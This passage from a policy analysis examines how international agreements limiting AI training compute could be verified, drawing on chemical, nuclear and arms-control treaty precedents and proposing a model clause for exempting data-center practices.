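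The defense works less well against a state's other duties. If the state promised that nobody on its territory would exceed the training limit, it has broken that promise no matter who hid the run. If it promised only to take reasonable precautions, the dispute is about what it did to prevent or discover the run. Britain lost a case of this kind in 1872. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard had built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and Britain argued that its law gave it too little power to intervene. The arbitrators rejected this argument and awarded the United States $15.5 million for damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships.

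The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private violators by requiring each member to pass laws that apply the treaty's prohibitions to its own nationals and punish violations (Tucker, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*). For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests also requiring providers and host governments to report violations, and treating a failure to report as a possible sign of complicity. This is reasonable when a provider can see a customer using thousands of chips for months, but it would be unfair to infer complicity from a failure to report encrypted code that the provider could not read.

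Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not invoke its internal law, including its secrecy laws, to justify failing to perform a treaty. Private contracts are an even weaker excuse, since a state can override them by law. However, Article 27 helps a verifier only if the treaty requires the government to disclose the information. If the treaty exempts current confidentiality practices, a government that keeps the information secret may be complying with it.

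A confidentiality law passed after signature should not count as a current practice if "current" means current on the day of signature. The 1972 list of activities would not cover it anyway. A harder case is an old law applied to information that used to be open. For example, after signing an agreement in 2027, a government might use a 2024 secrecy law to classify a data center's logs in 2028. It could say it had always classified sensitive information, but the verifier would have lost something it could see at signature, much as Soviet analysts did when the Minuteman shelters grew. An exemption for "current" practice should not protect that change.

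### How chemical weapons inspectors handle secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies to private chemical plants as well as military sites. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* that lets states protect whatever secrets they think necessary, "provided that they fulfil their obligations to demonstrate compliance". No practice is exempt just because it is customary.

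The strictest test of this rule is a challenge inspection, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives this timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country | The OPCW names the site |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
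| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours after arrival | The host has brought the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host gives access inside the boundary, even if the two sides spent up to 72 hours at the site arguing about where it runs |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspection ends unless the host agrees to extend it |
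| 72 hours after the inspectors return to base | They submit a preliminary report |

The two sides negotiate managed access inside the boundary, which means an inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let the inspectors check compliance. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to testing for banned substances or their traces, so that the inspectors don't learn a plant's recipes. It can also ask them to choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering every one.

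Under the chemical treaty, the host then has to make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover. If it gives less than full access, it must try to answer the question in another way. It may protect national security but may not use this right to conceal a violation. Under SALT I, by contrast, a government that established an exemption could keep its roof without further explanation.

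The procedure can still fail because the host decides how much of a cover to lift, and the parties can disagree about what is "reasonable". But the inspectors must report how much access and cooperation they received, so other governments will at least know about any obstruction.

Further rules protect what the inspectors learn. Inspectors may record only facts relevant to compliance, and sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked at the site. Staff must sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) grades the sensitivity of information partly by the damage its release could do to a commercial firm. The OPCW investigates suspected leaks and can discipline staff, but it accepts no liability for leaks, so a company whose formula leaked would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

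### How nuclear inspectors handle secrets

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret nuclear program in Iraq that routine inspections of declared sites had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. In 1997 the IAEA's members responded with a model "Additional Protocol", which gives inspectors access to more places and information. The protocol's text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*.

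The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice before access and explain its reasons. If inspectors are already visiting a site, they can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. When something in a state's declaration looks wrong, the state usually gets a chance to explain before the IAEA asks for access. The IAEA reports what it did within 60 days, and gives its findings on any open question within 30 days of reaching them.

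A state can request managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety, or information that would help others build nuclear weapons. Article 7 forbids arrangements that would stop the IAEA from obtaining "credible assurance" that no undeclared nuclear material or activities are present. For some locations, a state that can't provide access must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means, such as samples from a neighboring site.

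States can also tell the IAEA in advance where they may want managed access. The same rule would suit data centers. An operator could declare that a certain hall serves hospitals, so a later request to cover the screens there would not look like a sudden attempt to hide something. The hall would still be open to inspection.

The nuclear and chemical deadlines would suit data centers less well. Nuclear material is hard to remove without leaving traces, but an operator can delete a log in seconds. The chemical inspectors' exit checks cover vehicles other than private cars and don't cover people, so an employee could carry out an AI model on a drive in their pocket. Either procedure would also need to require operators to preserve all records from the moment of notice.

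### American exceptions

In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. Congress was more cautious when it passed the law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. The U.S. Code's *Title 22* still contains several limits from that law:

- The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security.
- No sample collected in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
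- If the owner or operator does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.
- Inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it.

Supporters wanted to protect national security and companies' confidential information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The law also let companies claim compensation from the US government if OPCW staff leaked their secrets, for which the OPCW itself refuses liability. Critics thought the law demanded too little proof.

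The refusal power drew the most criticism. While Congress was still considering the law, Amy Smithson argued in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology) that this power contradicted the duty to accept challenge inspections. She pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's own safeguards. Inspectors would seldom need to send samples to an outside laboratory, but when they did, the analysis might determine whether a country had cheated. She also predicted that other governments would exploit the same loopholes.

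By 2001, according to Tucker, India and Russia had taken steps to copy the American exceptions. Members had also weakened inspections in other ways. Host officials could copy everything in the inspectors' notebooks, laptops and cameras before the inspectors left an industrial site. American officials restricted access to chemical plants so tightly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals. Tucker reported that the companies were generally willing to compromise and that the government was not. Under an AI agreement, officials could similarly cite customers' privacy to resist an inspection that the customers themselves would accept.

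The warrant rule is much easier to defend than the refusal power. The convention lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches, and a judge can check whether the grounds for an inspection are adequate. The convention has no provision for refusing an inspection altogether. American law lets the president refuse one, but under Article 27 that would not excuse a breach of the treaty. Still, even a fair warrant rule can obstruct a verifier whose best evidence is too secret to show a judge.

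Tucker noted that no member requested a challenge inspection in the first four years, although the United States publicly accused Iran of violations. He suggested that the United States might have been unwilling to reveal its intelligence, or afraid that Iran would demand an inspection in return. Those years therefore provide no evidence of how well the timetable above would work against a determined cheater.

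The United States also limited nuclear inspections. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, it voluntarily accepted an Additional Protocol but kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. The U.S. Code separately makes inspectors' access subject to the government's rights to limit it under that protocol.

### Inspecting one rented cluster

Managed access could apply to the earlier example of 1,000 H100s rented for 29 days. In this hypothetical case, the customer, a medical company in an EU country, says it used the chips to analyze patients' scans. A foreign government suspects a training run above 10^24 FLOP and asks an international inspectorate to check.

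The inspectorate gives the host government 24 hours' notice and its reasons, as the IAEA would. The provider has to preserve its records immediately. When the inspectors arrive, it gives them the number of chips, the dates, the power readings and the network traffic, with a code number in place of the customer's name. They check a random selection of machines and cables while the screens are off.

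The inspectors then need to know how much of the computing went to scans, but they don't need to know what all of it was used for. Using 8-bit numbers and running at half their peak speed, the rented chips could have performed about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Training above the limit would have taken at least 40 percent of the chip-hours, so the company only has to account for a little over 60 percent and can keep the rest secret.

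The inspectors could test the company's account by re-running parts of the reported work on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a version in which the verifier supplies and protects the chips, while the inspected party ensures that only the agreed results leave the room.

Suppose the company submits a record of all 694,000 chip-hours, divided into 1,000 equal segments, and the inspectors pick ten at random to re-run. If the company had invented 40 percent of the segments to hide a training run, the chance of picking only genuine ones would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. Re-running ten segments on 100 H100s would take about 69 hours, which fits within the 84 hours allowed for a chemical weapons inspection. The inspectors would have to time the work, because the company could have done real scans quickly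 and claimed that they took longer. They would also have to watch for fabricated results designed to pass the test.

| Recipient | What it receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted cluster | The code, model and scans for ten segments, deleted afterwards | The other 990 segments in usable form |
| Inspectors | The provider's records and the results of the re-runs | The company's name, code and patients' data |
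| Host government | The request, the reasons for it and a draft of the report | The scans, unless domestic law already gives it access |
| Foreign government | The conclusion and an assessment of how well the host cooperated | The provider's records and anything that identifies the company |

The inspectors would tell the foreign government whether the records were consistent with the limit, or that they could not tell. If the inspectors reported within 72 hours of finishing, as chemical weapons inspectors must after returning to base, the answer would come about a week after the notice, not counting travel. It would cover only this rental, not any work the company did with other providers.

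The visit itself needs no new technology, though physical inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone would still have to build a trusted cluster that both governments accepted. The cluster could be in the host country, so even a rule like the American ban on exporting samples would not prevent the test.

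European privacy law could prevent the inspectors from repeating the work, however. The GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, so the scans might be gone by the time the inspectors arrived. An honest company would then get the same "could not tell" finding as one that had destroyed the evidence. The host government could avoid this by passing a law that required customers above a certain size to keep encrypted copies for a few months.

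## Exempting existing data centers, chips and models by date

A law that made cloud customers keep encrypted copies of their data would affect companies that had already signed contracts and built their systems without this requirement. They would probably ask for an exemption for whatever they had before a certain date. The harm from this kind of grandfathering depends on the rule it lifts. Letting an old data center keep a roof over its cooling yard would deprive verifiers of one source of information, but exempting the site from all inspection would let its owner use it for forbidden training runs for as long as the chips last.

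### What the date could protect

An agreement could exempt buildings, installed chips, signed rental contracts, trained models or sites still under construction. Each needs its own test for when a change is large enough to end the exemption. Without one, owners can call major upgrades "modernization" or "maintenance", as they did with old radars and power plants.

For a building, the best measure is probably the power it can supply to its computers. An operator might lose the exemption if its upgrades together raise that supply more than 5 percent above the recorded figure. Without such a limit, a data center could grow a lot at the same address and stay exempt. Colossus 1 in Memphis grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so computing capacity can grow even if the power supply doesn't.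 The building's exemption therefore shouldn't extend to chips installed later.

The parties could list installed chips by serial number. Moving a listed chip to another site, or linking it into a larger cluster, should end its exemption. Repairs are trickier because a broken chip is replaced with a new one, but few chips break. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45 percent, or roughly five chips, were replaced each year because of failures. An allowance of 1 percent a year would cover ordinary failures, while an operator that replaced 20 percent would be upgrading.

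Serial numbers can be faked, though. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of the missing servers. Under a grandfather clause, someone could put an exempt chip's serial number on a new chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a stronger check, which is to switch the chip on and verify its identity using a built-in cryptographic key.

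A rental contract should lose its exemption when the parties renew it, add chips or change who uses them. An option to rent more chips later shouldn't count as an existing commitment, or a contract for 1,000 chips could protect another 20,000. The dispute over China's reactor sales to Pakistan is a good reason to require a copy of the contract at signature.

Trained models need some exemption because nobody can recall the copies that developers have already published. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Under the draft, people could keep using these models, but any further training would count as "post-training" and be limited to 10^23 FLOP. That is a tenth of the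 limit for a new model, and 1,000 H100s could reach it in about three days.

This trigger is easier to apply than a word like "significant", but the draft's definitions don't make clear whether several training runs on the same old model are counted together. If they aren't, a developer could do ten runs of just under 10^23 FLOP each, which is almost as much training as the draft allows for a whole new model.

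Sites under construction are the hardest to define. SALT I's exemption for launchers under construction was simpler because a half-built silo could be expected to hold one missile, whereas a data center's foundations don't reveal how fast its chips will be. An agreement could exempt only chips already at the site and set a deadline for installing them.

### Sites and practices after three years

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If total capacity also grows 2.5-fold a year, the share of it that already existed at signature is, after *t* years,

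$$\frac{1}{2.5^{t}}.$$

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If an agreement had taken effect that month, the two kinds of exemption would compare as follows:

| Years after signature | World total (million H100-equivalents) | Exempt if only existing chips are exempt | Exempt if a practice used at every site is exempt |
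|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 million (100%) | 15 million |
| 1 | 38 | 15 million (40%) | 38 million |
| 2 | 94 | 15 million (16%) | 94 million |
| 3 | 234 | 15 million (6%) | 234 million |

The exempted practice might be the way cloud providers encrypt their customers' data. After three years, that exemption would cover almost 16 times as much computing power as an exemption for existing chips.

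These figures assume that the total number of chips grows at nearly the same rate as sales of new chips, which is the rate Epoch AI reports. That holds only if sales have grown steadily for several years, so that most of the stock is recent. The figures also assume that the agreement does not affect chip sales, which is doubtful for an agreement meant to limit AI. At steady 2.5-fold annual growth, 9 million of the 15 million chips would have been added in the previous year. If the parties then held sales at 9 million a year, the total after three years would be 42 million, and the original 15 million would still make up 36 percent of it.

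The table also assumes that no old chip retires. Breakdowns, at 0.45 percent a year, would remove only 1.3 percent of the chips in three years. Owners mostly retire chips because newer ones are cheaper to run. If they had scrapped half of the original stock after three years and the total had still reached 234 million, the exempt share would be about 3 percent. But an exemption might encourage owners to keep old chips longer, as similar rules apparently did at American power plants.

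A small share of the world's computing capacity can still be dangerous. The four draft agreements with training limits that *How to Catch a GPU* compares set those limits between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. One percent of the January 2026 stock is 150,000 H100-equivalents. In a single cluster running at 40 percent of peak speed, these chips would reach the lowest limit in under five hours and the highest in a little over six months. They could still do so in 2029, when they would make up less than a tenth of a percent of the world's capacity.

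Grandfathering also gives companies and governments a reason to build before the date. Even if nobody hurried, setting the date a year later would increase the exempt stock from 15 million to 38 million H100-equivalents. A rush would increase it further, though factories can't quickly make many more chips. Companies and governments could more easily pour foundations, sign long rental contracts or start a large training run, so exempting these would invite the most abuse.

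One remedy is to choose a date that has already passed when the negotiators announce it. SALT II did this on a small scale by setting its baseline for missile upgrades seven weeks before the treaty was signed. A past date is unfair to companies that invested in good faith. Inspectors also can't go back to count what a building held on that date, but they could check sales records and archived satellite images.

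### Chips without the right features

Future verification may need features that the chips in today's data centers lack. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the features that treaty verification needs most are still in research and development. They include on-chip meters that measure computing, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches. Until manufacturers add these features, every chip they sell will increase the number of chips without them.

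Checking a chip's location is easier. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its built-in key. Because signals take time to travel, a fast reply shows the chip is nearby. Developers have tested a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia's version will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

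This could bring many existing chips under some monitoring through a software update, but it wouldn't reveal their workloads. It also works only when a chip is installed and connected, and an owner with something to hide could refuse the update. The Chip Security Act, which a US House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks for exported chips, so it would do little about chips already installed in American data centers.

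The parties could exempt older chips, retrofit them or move them to monitored sites. Exempting them costs nothing at first and is reasonable for a university with a handful of chips. But exempting large clusters would leave a serious gap, because anyone planning a forbidden training run would look for exempt chips.

Retrofitting would let owners keep their chips where they are. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could take less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside an existing chip and check its computations. The commentary on the MIRI draft estimates that secure hardware in general would take two to five years to develop, and that retrofitting would then take one or two years if inspectors already know where the chips are. It also estimates that AI chips last only a few years, so many of today's chips could be out of service before the equipment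 is ready. Retrofitting makes more sense for chips sold shortly before secure chips reach the market.

Monitoring a site depends much less on what is inside the chips. Cameras, power meters and network sensors can work with chips of any age, though *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open whether such methods can cover every case. Moving chips is disruptive and requires a receiving site with spare space and power, so for a large data center it is simpler to install monitoring where the chips already are. This seems the best choice for most existing chips, since it could start before the secure hardware exists.

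### The MIRI draft's treatment of existing chips

The MIRI draft would require clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to be in declared and monitored facilities, with no general exemption for old hardware. Governments would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find these clusters, bring them into such facilities and submit a register of their chips, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't write them off and quietly repair them.

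Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if their operators added the necessary security and monitoring. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of shared sites. The draft also suggests that governments could buy chips or subsidize electricity to encourage owners to cooperate. Unlike an exemption, compensation addresses the owner's loss without leaving the chips unmonitored.

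The draft's researchers considered the objection that new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They replied that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and the arithmetic above supports this. They also rejected voluntary registration because they expected the United States and China to each assume the other was hiding chips.

Finding the chips is the weak point. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to tell which building it is in. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. Any they missed then could stay hidden for years.

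Owners could also prepare for the search. The draft forbids splitting up a cluster to escape the rules, but the ban wouldn't apply until the agreement took effect. Before then, the owner of 1,000 H100s could divide them among 63 buildings, with at most 16 in each. Chips that work together over a network still count as one cluster, so the owner couldn't legally use them for a joint training run. But the owner could secretly bring them back together. Sales records from before the agreement would protect best against this.

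The 120-day deadline looks ambitious. According to the draft's commentary, governments should be able to locate large data centers within days or weeks, but moving chips could take longer because the receiving sites might need to expand. The commentary also mentions a staged alternative, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. Inspectors could then start with the sites that matter most, but owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them.

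### The EU's transitional rules

The European Union's AI Act already contains a grandfather clause for AI. The Act regulates products that companies sell or use in the EU, and has nothing to do with concealment from another state's verifiers. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, delayed these rules and rewrote the exemption for older systems. The main dates are now:

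| AI system or model | On the EU market or in use before | When the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 | When its design changes significantly |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2, 2028 | When its design changes significantly |
| High-risk and intended for public authorities | The same two dates | When its design changes significantly, or by August 2, 2030 |
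| Generative systems that must mark their output as artificial | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |

The last row comes from the original Act of 2024, which the amendments left unchanged on this point.

Under the exemption for high-risk systems, if a company lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A hiring program that first went on sale in November 2027 could still be sold to private employers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk rules. The number of exempt products can therefore keep growing after the cut-off date, as it would under a usual-practice exemption. A similar rule for chips would be a mistake, because a single H100 sold before the date would exempt every H100 made afterwards.

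The trigger, "significant changes in their designs", also leaves room for dispute. The 2024 Act's preamble equates such a change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the change was foreseen in the system's first conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the rules. An exempt system may never have had one. Regulators would then lack a baseline, much as American officials did when they asked how the Soviet Union had converted its bombers. Like the American clean air rules, the trigger might discourage useful improvements.

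The delay made the exempt group larger. The rules for uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2, 2026, so companies gained 16 months to put more systems on the market before the cut-off. The EU delayed the rules because the technical standards that companies needed were late. An AI agreement could easily face the same problem. If its monitoring equipment wasn't ready on time, a cut-off date tied to the start of monitoring would move too.

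Two features of the EU's rules would suit an AI agreement better. With fixed end dates, like the one for public authorities, regulators don't have to prove a significant change in every case. The Act's outright bans, such as the one on certain manipulative systems, also apply to old products. An AI agreement could likewise apply its training limit to old data centers from the first day while giving them more time to install meters.

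## Drafting an exemption for an AI agreement

A cut-off date can determine which chips and buildings count as old, but operators will repeat practices such as encryption at every new site. The parties to an AI agreement would so have to write a separate exemption for those practices or decide to do without one. Two published drafts ban concealment with no such exemption next to the ban, and their writers apparently did not discuss the choice.

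### What the drafts contain

Article X of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, adopts most of the 1972 ABM Treaty's verification wording. Each party would use its national technical means (NTM), refrain from interfering with other parties' NTM, and avoid "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The ABM Treaty then exempts current practices, but the MIRI draft omits this exemption and moves on to cooperation against countries outside the agreement. The commentary cites the ABM Treaty as the source of the duties to use NTM and not to interfere with them, but doesn't mention the exemption.

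A companion draft appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Its *Article X* has the same ban, also without an exemption, which may be an oversight. The site's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls the text illustrative and acknowledges that its writers are not well-versed in international law.

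The gap matters more than it would have in 1972, because the MIRI draft defines NTM more broadly. Under its definition, a firewall might count as interference with cyber collection, and a customer's encryption might count as concealment. A government could reply that the draft protects only means used in line with international law, and that breaking into a company's computers violates that law. But states disagree about what international law allows in espionage, so this reply might not settle the dispute.

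The ban would add little at declared sites, since operators would have to accept continuous verification on the premises. The draft also overrides some existing secrecy by letting employees report violations despite any confidentiality contract. The closest it comes to an exemption is Article VII(5), which allows less physical access and more automated checks at sites sensitive for national security.

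The draft limits new models to 10^24 FLOP and further training of old ones to 10^23, and it sets a lower threshold of 10^22 for monitoring. Anyone planning a larger run than that would have to report it first, with the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in about seven hours, so this rule would affect many companies that train modest models. Developers couldn't lower the count by using less precise numbers, because the draft uses total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

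*How to Catch a GPU* compares three other proposals with training limits, all of them more permissive. One bans training above 10^25 FLOP, and the other two ban it above 10^27 and require a license from 10^25. The survey's lists of verification policies include no exemption for usual practices, though its researchers deliberately set aside legal and commercial obstacles. *The Closing Window* (2026) bases its plan on the MIRI draft's thresholds and chip monitoring. Researchers in China are also interested in the subject. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examined how far the two countries could cooperate on verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

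### Six designs

| Design | What operators could keep doing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Only what doesn't count as concealment | Ordinary security can look like a violation |
| The SALT I sentence | "Current" construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices | No date, and no mention of running or renting out computers |
| A closed list | Only the practices named | A listed practice can spread without limit, and the list goes out of date |
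| A recorded baseline with limits on size or frequency | What they did on the cut-off date, at the same scale | Parties may record more than they really do |
| Substitute evidence | Listed practices, if they replace the information the verifier loses | Both sides have to trust the replacement |
| Expiry, or changes only to narrow it | Exempt practices, until the next deadline | Operators will press for extensions |

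The SALT I sentence might protect a roof but not the encryption of rented chips, even though customers need encryption much more. A closed list of exemptions could include encryption and leave out roofs.

Requiring substitute evidence is the most useful of the six conditions because it gives the verifier something in return. It also depends the most on technology, much of which is not ready according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Scher and Thiergart found that physical access can often make up for this, so the parties could start with simpler evidence, such as chip counts, power readings and billing records.

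Making an exemption expire deals with a problem that the other designs leave open. The MIRI draft cites evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a model that needed 100 chips when the parties signed would need only about four of the same chips three years later. An exemption for customers with fewer than 100 chips might therefore be harmless at first and dangerous by then. The draft would restrict research to slow this trend, but it says that some progress is likely to continue.

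Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a fixed time limit on a whole agreement is easy to verify and has good precedents, but gives interested groups a date around which to lobby governments. Cloud companies would surely lobby to renew an exemption, but expiry still puts the verifier in a better position. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China must both agree to amendments, so either could block the narrowing of a permanent exemption that it found useful. If the exemption expires by default, the state that wants to keep it has to persuade the other.

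### How precise to be

Graybeal warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that exact limits can encourage the other side to design around them. His example was the promise in SALT I not to test air defense equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning as if it were part of a missile defense. If the treaty had defined this with numerical limits, the Soviets could have tested just below them. Vague wording also kept American monitoring methods secret, because a list of the missile data the Americans needed would have revealed how they monitored tests.

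Yet Graybeal also called clear, mutually agreed definitions essential to an agreement's survival. He told the senators that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention and that only the letter counted with the Soviets. This weakens his case for vagueness, since a government that respects only the letter will interpret vague wording in its own favor. He also warned negotiators against "solving" a problem by leaving it for the SCC to work out.

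The SCC's record includes a case in which precise terms worked. In July 1974 it completed procedures that gave each side four months to dismantle an old missile launcher after the submarine replacing it began sea trials. The Soviets later missed the deadline for about 41 launchers. They admitted this before the Americans could raise it, gave a date for catching up, and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until they had caught up. Graybeal called it the only clear Soviet violation he knew of. The Soviets had no comparable reason to admit anything about their nets and sheds, because nobody could say exactly what "deliberate" and "current" ruled out.

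The exemption needs to be more precise than the ban. A vague ban helps a government that wants to challenge a practice, which is the advantage Graybeal had in mind, but a vague exemption helps the government being challenged. Both sentences were vague in 1972, so each side could cite one of them against the other side. A general ban with an exact exemption would still leave governments able to bring challenges but would make evasion harder, because anything the exemption doesn't clearly cover stays under the ban.

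Numerical limits in an exemption can still encourage evasion. Customers might, for example, split a rental among several accounts. The MIRI draft addresses a similar problem by adding a general rule to its limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The rule forbids owners to rotate chips among sites "to defeat monitoring", so an owner who stays just under the limit can still face a challenge.

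### Broad or narrow

The best argument for a broad exemption is that governments might not sign without one. The MIRI draft predicts that intelligence agencies and armed forces will resist monitoring, and it allows lighter checks at sensitive sites partly to make the agreement more acceptable. It also lists leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's risks. Finke argues that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. Companies would probably also resist the cost of meters and inspections.

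The case for a narrow exemption is that a verifier can miss far more when sites are concealed. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. If someone is, it cannot rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it considers the largest difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. An exemption that made covered equipment yards and secret power contracts normal everywhere would help such a site blend in.

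A broad exemption would also benefit some states more than others. Graybeal described secrecy as a national asset for the Soviets, who expected something in return for giving any of it up. An exemption for current practices likewise rewards whichever state is more secretive on the cut-off date. Foreign analysts can already learn a lot from American permits and utility filings, while China more often covers its substations and has stricter secrecy laws. An exemption for buildings and official records would therefore probably favor China. An exemption for customer confidentiality would help the United States more, because its companies run most of the largest international clouds.

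China might object to that second exemption in particular. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Finke puts the current American lead at around seven months. Chinese negotiators could reasonably fear that American developers would use their customers' privacy rights to conceal work that extends this lead. Smaller countries with few satellites would gain from narrow exemptions and shared inspections, unless they earn money by hosting other countries' data centers.

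Among companies, cloud providers with thousands of customers would benefit most from a broad exemption. A developer that owns its data centers and doesn't rent them out could supply substitute evidence more easily, because it wouldn't need anyone else's consent. If each operator could keep its own past practice, the most secretive operators would benefit most, and a new company would have no past practice to claim. Applying the same conditions to all operators would avoid both problems.

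### A model clause

The following illustrative text does not come from any government proposal or published draft. It combines a closed list, a baseline, substitute evidence and expiry. It assumes that the agreement's definition of NTM excludes cyber intrusion, so a firewall needs no exemption.

> 1. No Party shall use, or allow on its territory, a measure that impedes verification of this Agreement by national technical means or inspection, whatever the measure's purpose.
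> 2. A measure listed in the Annex is exempt at a declared site as long as the Party supplies the substitute evidence that the Annex requires.
> 3. For a measure recorded in the baseline of [date], this evidence is due within 120 days. For a new or enlarged measure, the Party shall give 60 days' notice and supply the evidence from the first day.
> 4. If the evidence stops, the operator shall restore it within 14 days or switch off the chips concerned.
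> 5. Operators shall keep records of chip use for at least two years. No exemption applies to this duty.
> 6. A Party that relies on an exemption must show that it meets the conditions.
> 7. The Annex expires after three years unless all Parties renew it. On renewal they may narrow an entry but not widen it.

The Annex might begin with three entries:

| Measure | Substitute evidence |
|---|---|
| Encryption of rented chips | None for customers with fewer than 100 H100-equivalents in total. For others, the provider's records and samples of the work for inspectors to re-run |
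| A roof over cooling or power equipment | A count of the equipment before the roof goes on, and a meter on the site's power supply |
| Restricted access to a classified site | A count of the chips, a power meter and checks on the links between chips, within a fixed total of chips for each Party |

The first paragraph drops the word "deliberate", as the INF Treaty did, so nobody has to prove a motive. The baseline determines only how soon the evidence is due, so parties have little reason to exaggerate it. Still, 120 days is long enough for 1,000 H100s to complete four consecutive training runs of 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have to visit the larger sites during that period.

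### Four tests

If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 29 days and encrypts everything, the provider can't see the workload. The exemption applies if the provider hands over its records and the customer lets inspectors re-run samples under managed access. If the customer refuses, the provider has 14 days to persuade it or switch the chips off. Fourteen days is about half the time the customer would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. With 10,000 chips, the customer could reach that total in three days, so larger rentals would need a shorter deadline.

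The clause also fails if the customer splits the rental among accounts under different names, each with fewer than 100 chips. This is a violation because the Annex counts a customer's total, but providers might discover it only by comparing their records.

**A new roof over cooling equipment.** An operator wants to cover its cooling yard a year after signature because the neighbors have complained about the noise. The model clause, unlike the 1972 wording, makes the reason irrelevant. Before the roof goes on, the operator must give notice, inspectors must count the fans, and a meter must be working. An operator that builds first and reports later breaks the agreement, even if the neighbors did complain.

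Even with this clause, lawful roofs would make undeclared sites harder to spot. The parties could limit the number of covered yards, but they would then have to refuse some operators who had good reasons to cover theirs.

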